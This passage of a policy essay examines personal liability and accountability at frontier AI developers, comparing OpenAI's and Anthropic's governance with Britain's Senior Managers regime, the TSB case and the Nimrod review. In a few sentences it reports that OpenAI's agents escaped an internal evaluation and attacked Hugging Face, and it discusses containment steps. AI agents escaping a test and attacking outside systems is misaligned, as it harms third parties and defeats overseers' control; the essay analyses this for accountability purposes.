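OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal powers may have little effect in practice. In November 2023, its directors, who had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, fired Sam Altman as chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff put pressure on the board. Many of the staff held valuable shares in the company. Altman returned five days later, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned, although no court had found that the directors did anything wrong.

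OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 on terms it had agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all the directors of the business, although it held only about 26% of the shares. Anthropic's trust can fill three board seats without anyone else's consent.

The Foundation also has a safety and security committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards. Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.

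This committee is much closer to being a decision-maker than Anthropic's trust is. If OpenAI released a model that the committee knew to be dangerous, its members couldn't say they had only appointed the directors or received a briefing. The power to halt a release wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents escaped from an internal evaluation. But the power to require safeguards might have, if the committee had known enough about the evaluation beforehand.

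A serious weakness of the arrangement is that the same people could sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. The terms required only that, within a year, the Foundation have at least two directors, including Kolter, who weren't on the company's board. Directors may not try very hard when they supervise themselves, so a lot depends on Kolter and his committee.

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the Foundation's directors answer to state attorneys general, who supervise charities on the public's behalf and can go to court if directors neglect a charity's purpose. An attorney general doesn't lose money when a launch is delayed, but may lack technical staff or not want to fight a large local employer.

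The table compares the people who oversee these companies.

| Person | Main duty | Who can enforce it | Usual protection from damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of an ordinary Delaware company | Set up and heed a reporting system, for the company's sake | Shareholders, in the company's name | Exculpation for carelessness, but not bad faith |
| Director of a public benefit corporation | The same, and balance profit against other interests | Shareholders; a minimum stake for suits about the balance | The same; a disinterested failure to balance normally doesn't count as bad faith |
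| Anthropic trustee | Use the trust's powers to keep the company to that balance | Other trustees, the company, Founder LLC and very large investors | Depends on the trust agreement, which can't excuse wilful misconduct |
| OpenAI Foundation director | Pursue the nonprofit's mission | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Delaware allows exculpation for carelessness, but not bad faith |

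### Should power over the board carry liability?

People who can choose and remove directors have some power to prevent a disaster, and it seems odd that they should risk nothing if they fail to use it. Companies also benefit from such oversight. Anthropic has told investors that its trust is independent enough to ensure the company strikes the right balance, and customers may trust Claude partly for that reason. If the trustees do nothing, the trust could be worse than none, because directors and regulators may relax, believing that somebody else is watching.

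The events at OpenAI in 2023 strengthen this argument. Directors who confront a popular chief executive can lose their seats and make enemies of the staff and investors, while those who keep quiet usually lose nothing. Liability for ignoring a clear warning would make keeping quiet risky too. It might also help a nervous trustee, who could tell the founders that she was legally required to act.

But anyone considering the job of trustee would have good reason to turn it down. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so they gain nothing from a successful launch, but they could lose their savings over a bad one. Insurance can cover some of that risk. In 1986, Delaware's legislators feared that liability would drive directors away, so they removed liability for carelessness. This shows how seriously they took the danger, but not how many directors would have resigned.

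Trustees who stayed might start deferring to management. Delaware law generally protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from a company's officers and experts. If trustees had a similar defence, their safest course would be to collect a signed assurance from the Responsible Scaling Officer and ask nothing more. A trustee who questioned the assurance and then approved the plan would be at greater legal risk, because she would have revealed her doubts.

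Trustees who could be liable for approving a Risk Report, but not for rejecting one, might instead be tempted to reject every report. That could make Anthropic safer for a while, but it would also hold back models whose benefits outweighed their risks. Reports that don't rely heavily on competitors' models don't need the trust's approval, so executives would have a strong reason to write those, and the trustees could end up deciding less than they do now.

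Much of this disagreement is about who can sue. Under the present agreement, heavier liability would mostly help the founders, the company and its largest investors threaten a trustee who stood in their way. Heavier liability would make more sense if an attorney general or an independent enforcer could bring the case, and only when a trustee had approved a report she knew to be false or deliberately ignored a warning she could have acted on. A trustee who read the evidence, asked about the gaps and made an honest mistake would then face little risk.

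A court could remove a trustee, ban her from similar posts or order the trust to commission an outside review. These measures would be more useful than damages, because no trustee could pay for a catastrophe. The trustees would also need their own staff, since five people with other careers can't check a long technical report in a weekend.

Anthropic could make its trustees more answerable without changing the law by publishing each trustee's vote on a Risk Report and the reasons they gave. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues could consult that record when deciding whom to reappoint. Publishing the votes would help less if all five trustees had voted the same way.

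## Is it better to name several people in advance?

Chief executives, safety officers, directors and trustees can each fairly answer for part of a model's safety, but after a disaster outsiders may struggle to work out who was responsible for which part. A law could make the company record this in advance. The EU's code of practice suggests how AI developers might divide the work but attaches no personal penalty. American aviation rules focus on one accountable executive. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, names several people and lets regulators punish them.

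### How Britain came to name its bankers

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability for the 2008 financial crisis by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) quotes the commission's statement that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. It runs the regime jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers.

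The regime works like this:

1. The firm identifies its senior managers. They include the chief executive, the heads of finance and operations, and the directors who chair the board and its main committees.
2. A regulator must approve each of them before they start work.
3. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The law also prescribes certain duties, such as overseeing outsourcing and the treatment of whistleblowers, which the firm must assign to someone on the list.
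4. The firm combines the statements into a map of its management, which lets a regulator look for duties that nobody owns.
5. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator finds out whose area it was in and asks whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent it.

Below this level, the firm itself must certify every year that staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. It must also ask previous employers for references covering the past six years, so that people with bad records can't quietly move to another bank.

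In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone, but that doesn't make approval automatic, because a firm that expects a refusal can withdraw first. Still, the PRA interviewed only about 5% of candidates.

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a regulator can act against a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area, or who broke the regulators' conduct rules, which include a similar duty. The PRA considers the firm's size and complexity, and whether the manager arranged and supervised any delegation properly. A manager who chose competent people and checked their work should therefore avoid liability even if those people failed. This is more lenient than the test in *Park*, which starts from the officer's power to prevent the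 violation.

The law that Parliament passed in 2013 would have made a senior manager guilty of misconduct whenever the bank broke a rule in her area, unless she could prove that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Ministers abandoned this in 2015, before the regime began, and the regulator now has to prove that she didn't take them. The original rule made some sense because the bank usually holds the evidence. But it could have punished a careful manager who kept poor records, and regulators need it less than an ordinary claimant would because they can demand documents.

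### What the first ten years show

To evaluate the regime, the PRA surveyed 140 firms and their senior managers, questioned its own supervisors, held interviews and looked at regulatory data. About 95% of respondents thought the regime had improved behaviour. The PRA advised some caution about this figure because firms were answering their own regulator. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample covered less than 10% of the financial firms concerned. The sample's size seems a smaller problem than whether firms answered candidly, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 if they do.

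The Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, although the survey covered a wider group of staff by 2019. These employees had less reason to flatter the regulator.

None of these figures measures whether banks took fewer dangerous risks. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, researchers have no good comparison group, because all British banks joined on the same day. Insurers didn't join fully until the end of 2018, but they make a poor comparison because their top managers were already under similar rules. When the PRA looked at pay, it found that firms had reported nearly 400 incidents between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's bonus, but the data didn't show that the regime had caused more or larger cuts.

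Firms and regulators have rarely punished senior managers. In about four and a half years, firms told the PRA of only 16 cases in which they had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, though there were about 7,850 senior posts. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and its completed cases mostly concerned older standards. The FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, according to Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*. Far fewer investigations have ended in a published penalty. In one that did, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower.

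The PRA replies that it uses the regime mainly to supervise banks. In its letter to a bank after an important meeting, it increasingly asks for a named senior manager to fix each serious risk. About 70% of its supervisors said the regime had helped them hold people to account. This is a reasonable defence, since a manager who fixes the problem after such a letter never appears in the enforcement statistics. But much of the benefit then depends on supervisors meeting the firm regularly.

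Most firms said the regime hadn't stopped them from recruiting the people they needed. Some found it harder to attract people from IT and digital services, partly because demand for those skills was high. The PRA had too little data to say whether the regime put outsiders off. AI developers recruit from the same fields, so it is still unclear whether liability would drive away good candidates.

Britain is now loosening the regime. The government and the two regulators want to halve the burden it places on firms. The government said in its consultation response, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), that it would take the annual certification of staff and the detailed rules on statements of responsibilities out of statute. Regulators could then write their own, lighter versions. They could also let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator, without waiting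 for approval, though appointees would have the same duties as before.

Firms complained that yearly certification meant thousands of assessments with little benefit, and most respondents supported the changes. A minority warned that without prior approval, a group's headquarters could press a subsidiary to appoint someone unsuitable. The bill that would make these changes had its second reading in the House of Lords on 8 June 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). Nobody in this debate appears to want to abandon the core practice of naming senior managers and holding them to a standard of reasonable steps.

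### The bank that changed its computers

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, used to run on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell took over TSB in 2015 and wanted to move it to a new British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries (SABIS) would build the platform and run it with help from 85 other suppliers.

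TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was in charge of the move. He had come from Sabadell, where he had also been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish arm, so he was now overseeing a company he had once led. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), TSB's documents made him responsible for designing and managing the move, for the relationship with SABIS, and for the risk that the move would make the bank's services unstable.

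TSB moved a few services early, including its mobile app and cash machines. These services had problems, which Abarca and other executives described in an October 2017 report, but Abarca didn't make TSB formally reassess whether SABIS could handle the rest. In early April 2018, TSB asked SABIS for assurance that the platform was ready. SABIS replied that some tests were unfinished but it felt comfortable about them, and that three of its four most critical suppliers had confirmed they were prepared. The fourth confirmed on 10 April. All but one of these confirmations mentioned tasks or tests still to be done.

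On 17 April, Abarca signed a statement for the board that said of SABIS's confirmation, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He hadn't asked SABIS to update its letter or checked whether it had examined its suppliers' promises. The directors received his statement in a 972-page memo that didn't include the letter he had relied on.

TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived safely, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had trouble. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible.

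Five years later, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620. This was 15% of his yearly income of about £777,000, less 30% because he settled. The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on SABIS's letter, which was partly a statement of good intentions, and that his conduct was outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job. It didn't find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB had already paid the PRA £18.9 million.

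Abarca appears to be the only person the regulators punished over the failure. They announced no penalty for Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, or for any director. Yet others also had reason to worry. In October 2017, TSB's chief risk officer reported to the board that the bank still couldn't understand its exposure to SABIS and the suppliers behind it. Another senior manager shared Abarca's responsibility for outsourcing.

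Each of the bank's top executives had signed a statement that their own department was ready. The statements were identical, except that Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS. That paragraph and his statement of responsibilities made it easy for the regulators to act against him, and may have made it easy to pursue no one else. The regulators may also have had good reasons not to pursue the others, since they would have had to prove that each had acted unreasonably.

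An AI developer could easily repeat Abarca's mistake. Suppose an outside contractor runs its dangerous-capability tests and writes that it expects to finish by the launch date without finding anything worrying. A head of safety who passes this on as assurance has told the chief executive only what the contractor expects. Releasing a model can be as hard to reverse as TSB's move was, because a developer can't take back a model that the public has downloaded. A certificate should therefore list the completed tests and include the evidence.

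### When the banker is watching an AI

Banks increasingly let AI systems make decisions, and the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to consider what this could mean for ordinary customers by 2030. His review came out in July 2026. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, explain its scale of five human roles, from most to least involved:

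- operator: the AI helps when a person asks
- collaborator: the person and the AI plan and act together
- consultant: the AI leads and the person gives guidance
- approver: the AI prepares the work and the person signs off the main steps
- observer: the AI carries out approved actions and the person monitors it.

Mills concluded that the regime works well for the first three roles. With approvers and observers, it could become harder to tell which senior manager was really responsible, and harder for that manager to show that she had taken reasonable steps. Mills suggested clearer guidance on what reasonable steps are and better tools for testing AI systems before and during use. He didn't propose a new senior post for AI. Kirk and colleagues, who advise financial firms, warn that it won't be enough to say a person is "in the loop". A firm should write down what that person does and when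 she can step in.

In 2025, the FCA told Parliament's Treasury Committee that existing rules, including those on senior managers, were adequate (BCLP, *AI Regulation in Financial Services*, 2025). In January 2026, the committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need before they rely on AI. Senior managers can hardly be confident that they are taking reasonable steps if nobody has said what those steps are. The FCA is preparing examples of good and poor practice, which may be less than the committee wanted.

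All of this concerns the bank that uses an AI system, not the company that made it. If a lender used an OpenAI model that wrongly turned people down for loans, one of the lender's senior managers might have to answer to the FCA, but nobody at OpenAI would. After the TSB case, that manager would be unwise to rely on a letter from OpenAI saying the model was ready.

The scale is still useful for thinking about frontier developers. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, the staff running the test were observers at most, because no one can approve each action of 1,200 agents. In a test like this, most of the reasonable steps come before it starts. The person responsible could check that the agents are properly cut off from the internet, limit how many run at once, set an alarm for unexpected connections and make sure someone on duty can shut the test down.

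### Letting the company find the culprits

Brent Fisse, a lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, proposed almost the reverse of the British approach in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability* (1993). After a failure, the company would work out who was responsible, under the supervision of a court.

A prosecutor would first prove that the company had done something the law forbids. The court would then require the company to investigate itself, report who was responsible, discipline those people and repair its procedures. If the court found the report honest and thorough, the company could escape the heaviest punishment. If the company had protected its executives or made a scapegoat of a junior employee, the court would punish it severely. Fisse and Braithwaite reasoned that a company knows far more about its own workings than a prosecutor does, and already has ways to discipline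 its staff.

Their approach would be better at identifying people whose role in a failure nobody foresaw. A statement of responsibilities written a year before the pharmacy case might not have covered the research lead's silence about the stolen password, but an internal investigator would probably find his notes. It would also work better after reorganisations, which can make a map of responsibilities out of date within months.

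Fisse and Braithwaite's proposal has two serious drawbacks. The investigation begins only after someone has suffered harm, so it does less to help managers know beforehand what they must watch. The company might also give the court an account that suits it. When Uber gave prosecutors evidence against its security chief, its former chief executive faced no charges. Under the proposal, a judge would have had to ask whether Uber's account of the former chief executive was complete, and would have needed something to compare it with.

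A court could compare the company's report with a map, drawn up in advance, of who is responsible for what. If the map assigned release decisions to the chief executive, but the company blamed only an engineer in its report, the court could demand an explanation. So naming people in advance and investigating afterwards seem to work better together than apart. Whoever investigates should report to the board or the court, since employees can't easily investigate a chief executive who can dismiss them.

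### A map for a frontier developer

As an illustration, the table below assigns five duties at an imaginary developer to five people. A real map would need many more entries.

| Duty | Owner | Reasonable steps before anything goes wrong | Where the map is still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Head of research | Set limits for each training run; report unexplained behaviour within a day | Nobody owns early versions that staff start using before training ends |
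| Internal deployment, including tests | Head of engineering | Approve risky uses and tests in writing; make sure someone can stop them | The security chief also owns the barriers around a test |
| Release | Chief executive | Read the full risk assessment and any objections; certify what the company has tested | Nobody owns what customers build by modifying the model |
| Security | Chief information security officer | Protect the model from theft; check that test systems are isolated | The head of engineering also relies on those checks |
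| Incident response | Chief operating officer | Rehearse shutdowns; tell victims and regulators quickly | The chief executive may also claim the decision to withdraw a model |

If two people are responsible for isolating a test and an agent gets out, the head of engineering can say that the barriers were the security chief's job, and the security chief can say that nobody told him how capable the agent was. The company could divide the duty more finely. The security chief would sign that he had checked the barriers against a description of the agent, and the head of engineering would sign that the description was accurate and that she wouldn't start the test without his signature. An investigator could then see which statement was false.

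Two owners might be better than one for withdrawing a released model, because a dangerous model is more likely to come off the market quickly if either the chief operating officer or the chief executive can withdraw it. The map should allow either to act alone, and require the chief executive to give written reasons for putting the model back. Both would then be answerable for leaving a model in use once they knew it was dangerous.

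The gaps are harder to deal with because nobody notices them until something happens that no one is responsible for. Suppose researchers find that a half-trained model is already good at writing code and start using it for their own work. The head of research hasn't finished training it, and the head of engineering hasn't approved it for internal use. The simplest solution is to say that internal deployment begins the first time anyone uses a model for real work, whatever stage its training has reached.

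Some dangers also don't come from any single model. Anthropic decided in November 2026, based on its overall pace of progress, that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Each of the five people on the map above could do their job perfectly while the company as a whole sped up until nobody could check its work. Somebody would have to be responsible for that danger, and the chief executive is the obvious choice, as the only person on the map with authority over all the others.

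A general rule could cover duties the company has forgotten by giving the chief executive any that the map doesn't assign to someone else. British regulators use a milder version of this idea. Abarca's post was in a category called "other overall responsibility", meant for the most senior person in an area that the standard posts don't cover. But it would be unfair to punish a chief executive heavily for a gap that no reasonable person would have seen, so the duty should be to search for gaps regularly and close any that turn up.

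### The same map without a regulator

A developer could adopt such a map now. It would help staff know whom to warn and might help a court or a journalist after an accident. If a large developer in California included the map in the safety framework it must publish and then ignored it, the state could fine the company under SB 53.

But no outsider would have to approve the people on the map. A chief executive who wanted a compliant security chief could appoint one without any outsider interviewing the candidate or asking a previous employer why he had left. In Britain, the possibility of a refusal can lead a bank to withdraw a weak candidate.

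Removing people would be harder too. British financial regulators can ban someone from senior posts anywhere in the industry, but an AI developer can only dismiss its own staff, who can then join a rival. The company would also judge whether its own executives had taken reasonable steps, and it would have a strong incentive to decide that they had if a victim was about to sue.

The loss hardest to notice would be supervisors' regular questions. British supervisors keep asking banks which named manager will fix a problem, and the PRA attributes most of the regime's success to people having a clear view of their duties and carrying them out. If no one asks about the map, it could soon become a document that staff do nothing with except update once a year.

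Private arrangements could replace part of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, could be given the power to approve the Responsible Scaling Officer's appointment and dismiss him. The trustees, who own no shares in the company, would be better placed than the chief executive to judge whether the officer was independent enough. They still couldn't ban him from the industry or force him to hand over his messages.

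## Does personal liability lead companies to spread or hide responsibility?

When the law makes someone personally liable for a danger, that person has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to make the decision look like someone else's. Critics worry that executives will mostly disguise their role. Good evidence shows that companies respond to liability by moving dangerous work elsewhere or by neglecting it. The evidence that individual executives rearrange decisions to protect themselves is much weaker, and nobody appears to have shown that this has happened at an AI developer.

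### Six ways to lower the risk of punishment

Suppose the chief executive in the pharmacy case had known that he could be personally liable for releasing an agent without reasonable safeguards. He could have waited three weeks for the safety lead to finish her tests. He could also have reduced his own risk in ways that did nothing for the patients:

- ask a committee of five to approve the launch, so that nobody's vote looks decisive
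- let a junior product manager approve it as a routine update
- tell his staff to send him only the conclusions of safety reviews
- appoint someone to sign for safety and take the blame
- have a separate company with little money release the agent
- get the developer or its insurer to promise to pay his legal costs and damages.

Leaving the decision to a committee or a junior employee, keeping the chief executive uninformed, and blaming a scapegoat all make it harder to prove that he was at fault. Using a separate company mainly protects the developer's money. Indemnification or insurance greatly reduces what the chief executive has to pay, but leaves his fault just as easy to prove.

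All of these except the scapegoat have legitimate uses. Five people may notice a danger that one would miss, a chief executive can't approve every update, and insurance helps to pay victims. So an outsider who sees five signatures can't tell whether the company wanted better judgement or less blame.

### The incentive in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how large the incentive could be. Suppose a launch has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and an approver found at fault must pay $10 million. If one person approves the launch and it causes serious harm, investigators have a 50% chance of proving she was at fault. Her expected cost is 2% × 50% × $10 million, or $100,000.

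Now suppose that five people approve the launch and can blame one another, so the chance of proving any one person's fault falls to 10%. Each now faces an expected cost of $20,000. Together they still face $100,000, but none of them has a reason to consider the total. If demanding another test would cause an approver $50,000 worth of trouble, it would be worth doing if she faced the $100,000 alone, but not when she faces only $20,000.

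The law could hold every signatory fully liable, as if each had decided alone. If that brought the chance of proof back to 50%, each signatory's expected liability would again be $100,000. The table also shows two other cases.

| Illustrative arrangement | Chance of harm | Chance of proving the person's fault | Share of the $10 million the person pays | Expected cost to each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
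| One approver | 2% | 50% | All | $100,000 |
| Five approvers who can blame one another | 2% | 10% | All | $20,000 |
| Five approvers who each answer in full | 2% | 50% | All | $100,000 |
| One approver who avoids hearing about problems | 4% | 5% | All | $20,000 |
| One approver whose company pays 90% | 2% | 50% | One-tenth | $10,000 |

Deliberate ignorance is the most worrying case because it makes the launch twice as dangerous while cutting the approver's expected liability by four-fifths. The danger doubles because nobody fixes the problems she never hears about.

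The committee may be less bad than it looks, because the table assumes that five people are no better than one at spotting danger. If their discussion halved the chance of harm, the public would be safer, even though each member would risk only $10,000. The table also leaves out guilt, a damaged reputation and prison, none of which an insurer can take on.

### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

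The best-known example of a designated scapegoat comes from the drug industry. *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Braithwaite, 1984) draws on interviews with 131 executives in the United States, Australia, Mexico, Guatemala and Britain. It reports that some companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail", who would take the blame if a court wanted to imprison someone for the company's crimes.

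Accounts differ on how many there were. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, says he found them in three companies, while Lexchin, who also writes about the drug industry, says two American executives had this job title. Either account shows that companies have sometimes chosen a scapegoat in advance, but not how often. The interviews are more than forty years old, and they can't show whether these companies would have behaved differently if their executives had faced less risk of prison.

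A scapegoat and an accountable executive can look the same on an organisation chart but differ in what they have the power to do. The aviation test would exclude a mere scapegoat because it requires final authority over operations and control of money and staff.

Companies can also choose a scapegoat after the harm. Braithwaite uses the legal scholar William Laufer's term "reverse whistleblowing" for top managers putting a disproportionate share of the blame on junior employees. A chief executive who stays in charge while the company negotiates with prosecutors can cooperate generously while making sure the evidence points to someone else. NYU's *Scapegoating* describes pressure on both sides to find individuals to punish, who may not be the ones ultimately responsible. Uber's deal to help convict its security chief at least created a temptation to scapegoat him.

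Braithwaite cites a count of 306 agreements under which companies avoided or postponed prosecution. Prosecutors charged 414 individuals in connection with them, or about 1.4 per agreement. This suggests that the agreements don't lead to many cases against individuals, but the figures don't show how many of the 414 were scapegoats.

Keeping leaders uninformed is harder to study, because a successful attempt leaves little evidence. In his 1975 book *Where the Law Ends*, the law professor Christopher Stone described how companies can arrange their communications so that bad news doesn't reach the top. Braithwaite would require employees to report serious breaches to the top of the organisation, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Braithwaite on Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry*. This would stop chief executives from arranging to be kept uninformed, though they could still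 ignore the warnings.

### Moving the danger to another company

Most statistical research on how liability is avoided is about companies trying to protect their assets, not officers trying to protect themselves, so its results apply only indirectly to personal liability.

Workers exposed to a dangerous chemical may not fall ill for decades, and the damages can then be enormous. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this gives large companies a reason to hand dangerous work to small ones, which may have closed or have little money by the time anyone sues. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when courts and legislators made liability stricter. The changes in liability were correlated with substantial changes in how fast small companies entered risky industries, and they concluded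 that handing off dangerous work in this way might be a significant problem.

But new firms can enter a risky industry for reasons other than shielding larger ones. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, built a model in which every firm can pay for all the harm it does, so none has a reason to hand work to a poorer firm. Stricter liability can still attract new firms in this model. If the expected damage grows faster than output, large firms become expensive to run, so they shrink and new firms fill the gap. This growth in small firms is part of an efficient response, so the pattern that Ringleb and Wiggins found doesn't prove that anyone was dodging liability.

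Research on pollution is also mixed. Austin and Alberini (2001), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared American states that introduced strict liability for polluters at different times. Strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability because they have less to lose, may have come to specialise in riskier processes, although their number had not necessarily grown.

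The same two economists found in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* that small firms in states with strict liability appeared to cause a disproportionate number of spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine. Strict liability did not help explain the number of spills of halogenated solvents. Together, the two papers suggest that liability can reduce danger overall while shifting some of the remaining danger to firms that can't pay for the damage.

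More direct evidence comes from the 1998 US Supreme Court decision *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder to hold some parent companies liable for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021) compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with others, before and after the decision. The affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9%. The increase seems to have come from spending less on pollution-control technology, not from producing more or moving work between plants. Plants without a parent company showed no such effect.

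This is better evidence than a count of small firms, because the companies didn't choose when the law would change. It also shows that companies can respond without reorganising, since their existing subsidiaries became less careful once the parent companies had less to lose.

Other companies have responded to environmental incidents by selling their most polluting plants, according to *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2022). The buyers face weaker pressure to clean up and often already do business with the seller. Pollution doesn't fall after the sale, but the seller's compliance costs do, and its environmental and social ratings improve. Investors may find it hard to trace environmental liabilities from one company to another, because companies rarely disclose them, even in industries where they are likely, according to research cited in *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard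 Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020).

Shell companies may also have helped drug makers escape penalties, according to a summary of a 2022 article about holding executives responsible. The summary is weak evidence because it comes from Mad in America, a campaigning website critical of psychiatry. The claim also concerns penalties on corporations rather than individuals.

Managers sometimes respond in the opposite way. In *Growing Out of Trouble?* (2010), Gormley and Matsa studied companies whose workers had been exposed to substances newly identified as carcinogens. Many of these companies, especially the financially weak ones, bought large businesses in unrelated fields. Gormley and Matsa attribute this mainly to managers who wanted to protect their own jobs and wealth from the company's risk. The threat to these managers was not prosecution, but this study comes closest to showing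 managers reshaping a company to protect themselves.

An AI developer could put its riskiest training runs in a subsidiary with few assets. That might protect the parent company's money, but the subsidiary's directors and managers would still be liable for their own conduct. To escape personal liability, an executive would have to find other people to run the subsidiary and give them real control. If she kept giving the orders, a court could still examine what she had done.

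### Who ends up paying

Executives have little reason to hide from a penalty that someone else will pay. *Can Corporate Regulation Handle Corporate Misconduct?* (Fairfax, 2011) describes how insurance and indemnification shift the cost of directors' and officers' liability to the company. Exculpation clauses may also protect directors from owing any damages.

Delaware law broadly lets a company indemnify a director or officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. If the company itself is the claimant, it can pay her legal expenses but not what she owes it. Insurance can cover that debt, because Delaware lets companies insure directors and officers against liabilities that the company may not indemnify. Insurers usually exclude deliberate fraud, so officers are better protected when they are careless than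 when they are dishonest.

In *Outside Director Liability* (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner looked for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies (those who weren't also managers) had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. They found 13. Enron's directors paid about $13 million and WorldCom's about $25 million after the frauds at those companies, but these were exceptions. Black and his colleagues thought that a negligent outside director mainly risked a damaged reputation and a lot of wasted time.

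Unlike the research on pollution, this study covers individuals, but not the executives who make most launch decisions. It also offers little evidence about regulators' fines and none about prison. Still, it suggests that the threat of damages is too weak to explain much of how an outside director at an AI company behaves. A director who expects an insurer to pay has less reason to be careful, but also less reason to avoid a committee seat or keep her doubts out of the minutes.

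AI may weaken this protection. Anthropic has warned investors that it could face a catastrophic incident it cannot insure against. If insurers refuse to cover AI catastrophes, or the damage exceeds the policy limit, directors and officers could be much more exposed than one would expect from the old figures.

### When nobody is trying to avoid blame

Ordinary reorganisation can also make responsibility disappear. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

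The danger should have been identified in the aircraft's safety case, a set of documents that lists its hazards and explains how the operator controls them. BAE Systems, a defence company, prepared the safety case for a team at the Ministry of Defence. BAE left many hazards open or unclassified but gave the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, endorsed the work without checking it properly. At the ministry, a senior engineer handed the project to a safety manager with too little experience and didn't supervise him adequately.

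Each party could assume that another had done the difficult part. Many people also believed the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave traced the wider failure to years of cuts and reorganisations, during which the ministry paid more attention to financial targets and less to whether aircraft were fit to fly. Fear of prosecution probably doesn't explain this, because the ministry has Crown immunity from prosecution under the main workplace safety law. Individual officials don't have that immunity, but Haddon-Cave didn't find that they had spread responsibility to protect themselves. He nevertheless named and criticised ten people, so he evidently thought he could identify individual failings within a bad system.

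The ministry responded by creating an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010 and naming "duty holders" for military flying. The three levels of duty holder are the commander who delivers the flying, a more senior officer, and the head of the service. Duty holders are personally accountable for keeping the risk to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. They can delegate tasks but not this accountability. If they can't reduce a risk far enough, they must stop the activity or refer the risk to someone with more authority.

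It's hard to tell whether duty holders have made flying safer, because the ministry introduced the new regulator at about the same time. But the accident is relevant to AI developers because they also reorganise often and use outside evaluators. If several teams at a developer each assume that another has tested a model, the result could be as bad as if an executive had deliberately arranged it. Removing personal liability wouldn't help then.

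### Has an AI developer done any of this?

Several arrangements at AI companies could make it harder to hold an individual responsible. At Anthropic, two executives approve each Risk Report together, and the company didn't say who determined in November that it had met its threshold for automating research. Few people can enforce the duties of Anthropic's trustees. OpenAI directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company can supervise themselves.

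None of this proves that companies meant to protect their executives from liability. Nobody appears to have published a memo, minutes or testimony showing that a frontier developer chose a decision procedure for that reason. The arrangements may have other explanations. Two approvers can also check each other, companies routinely write "we" in filings, Anthropic's lawyers have given other reasons for the design of its trust, and OpenAI agreed the terms of its reorganisation with two attorneys general.

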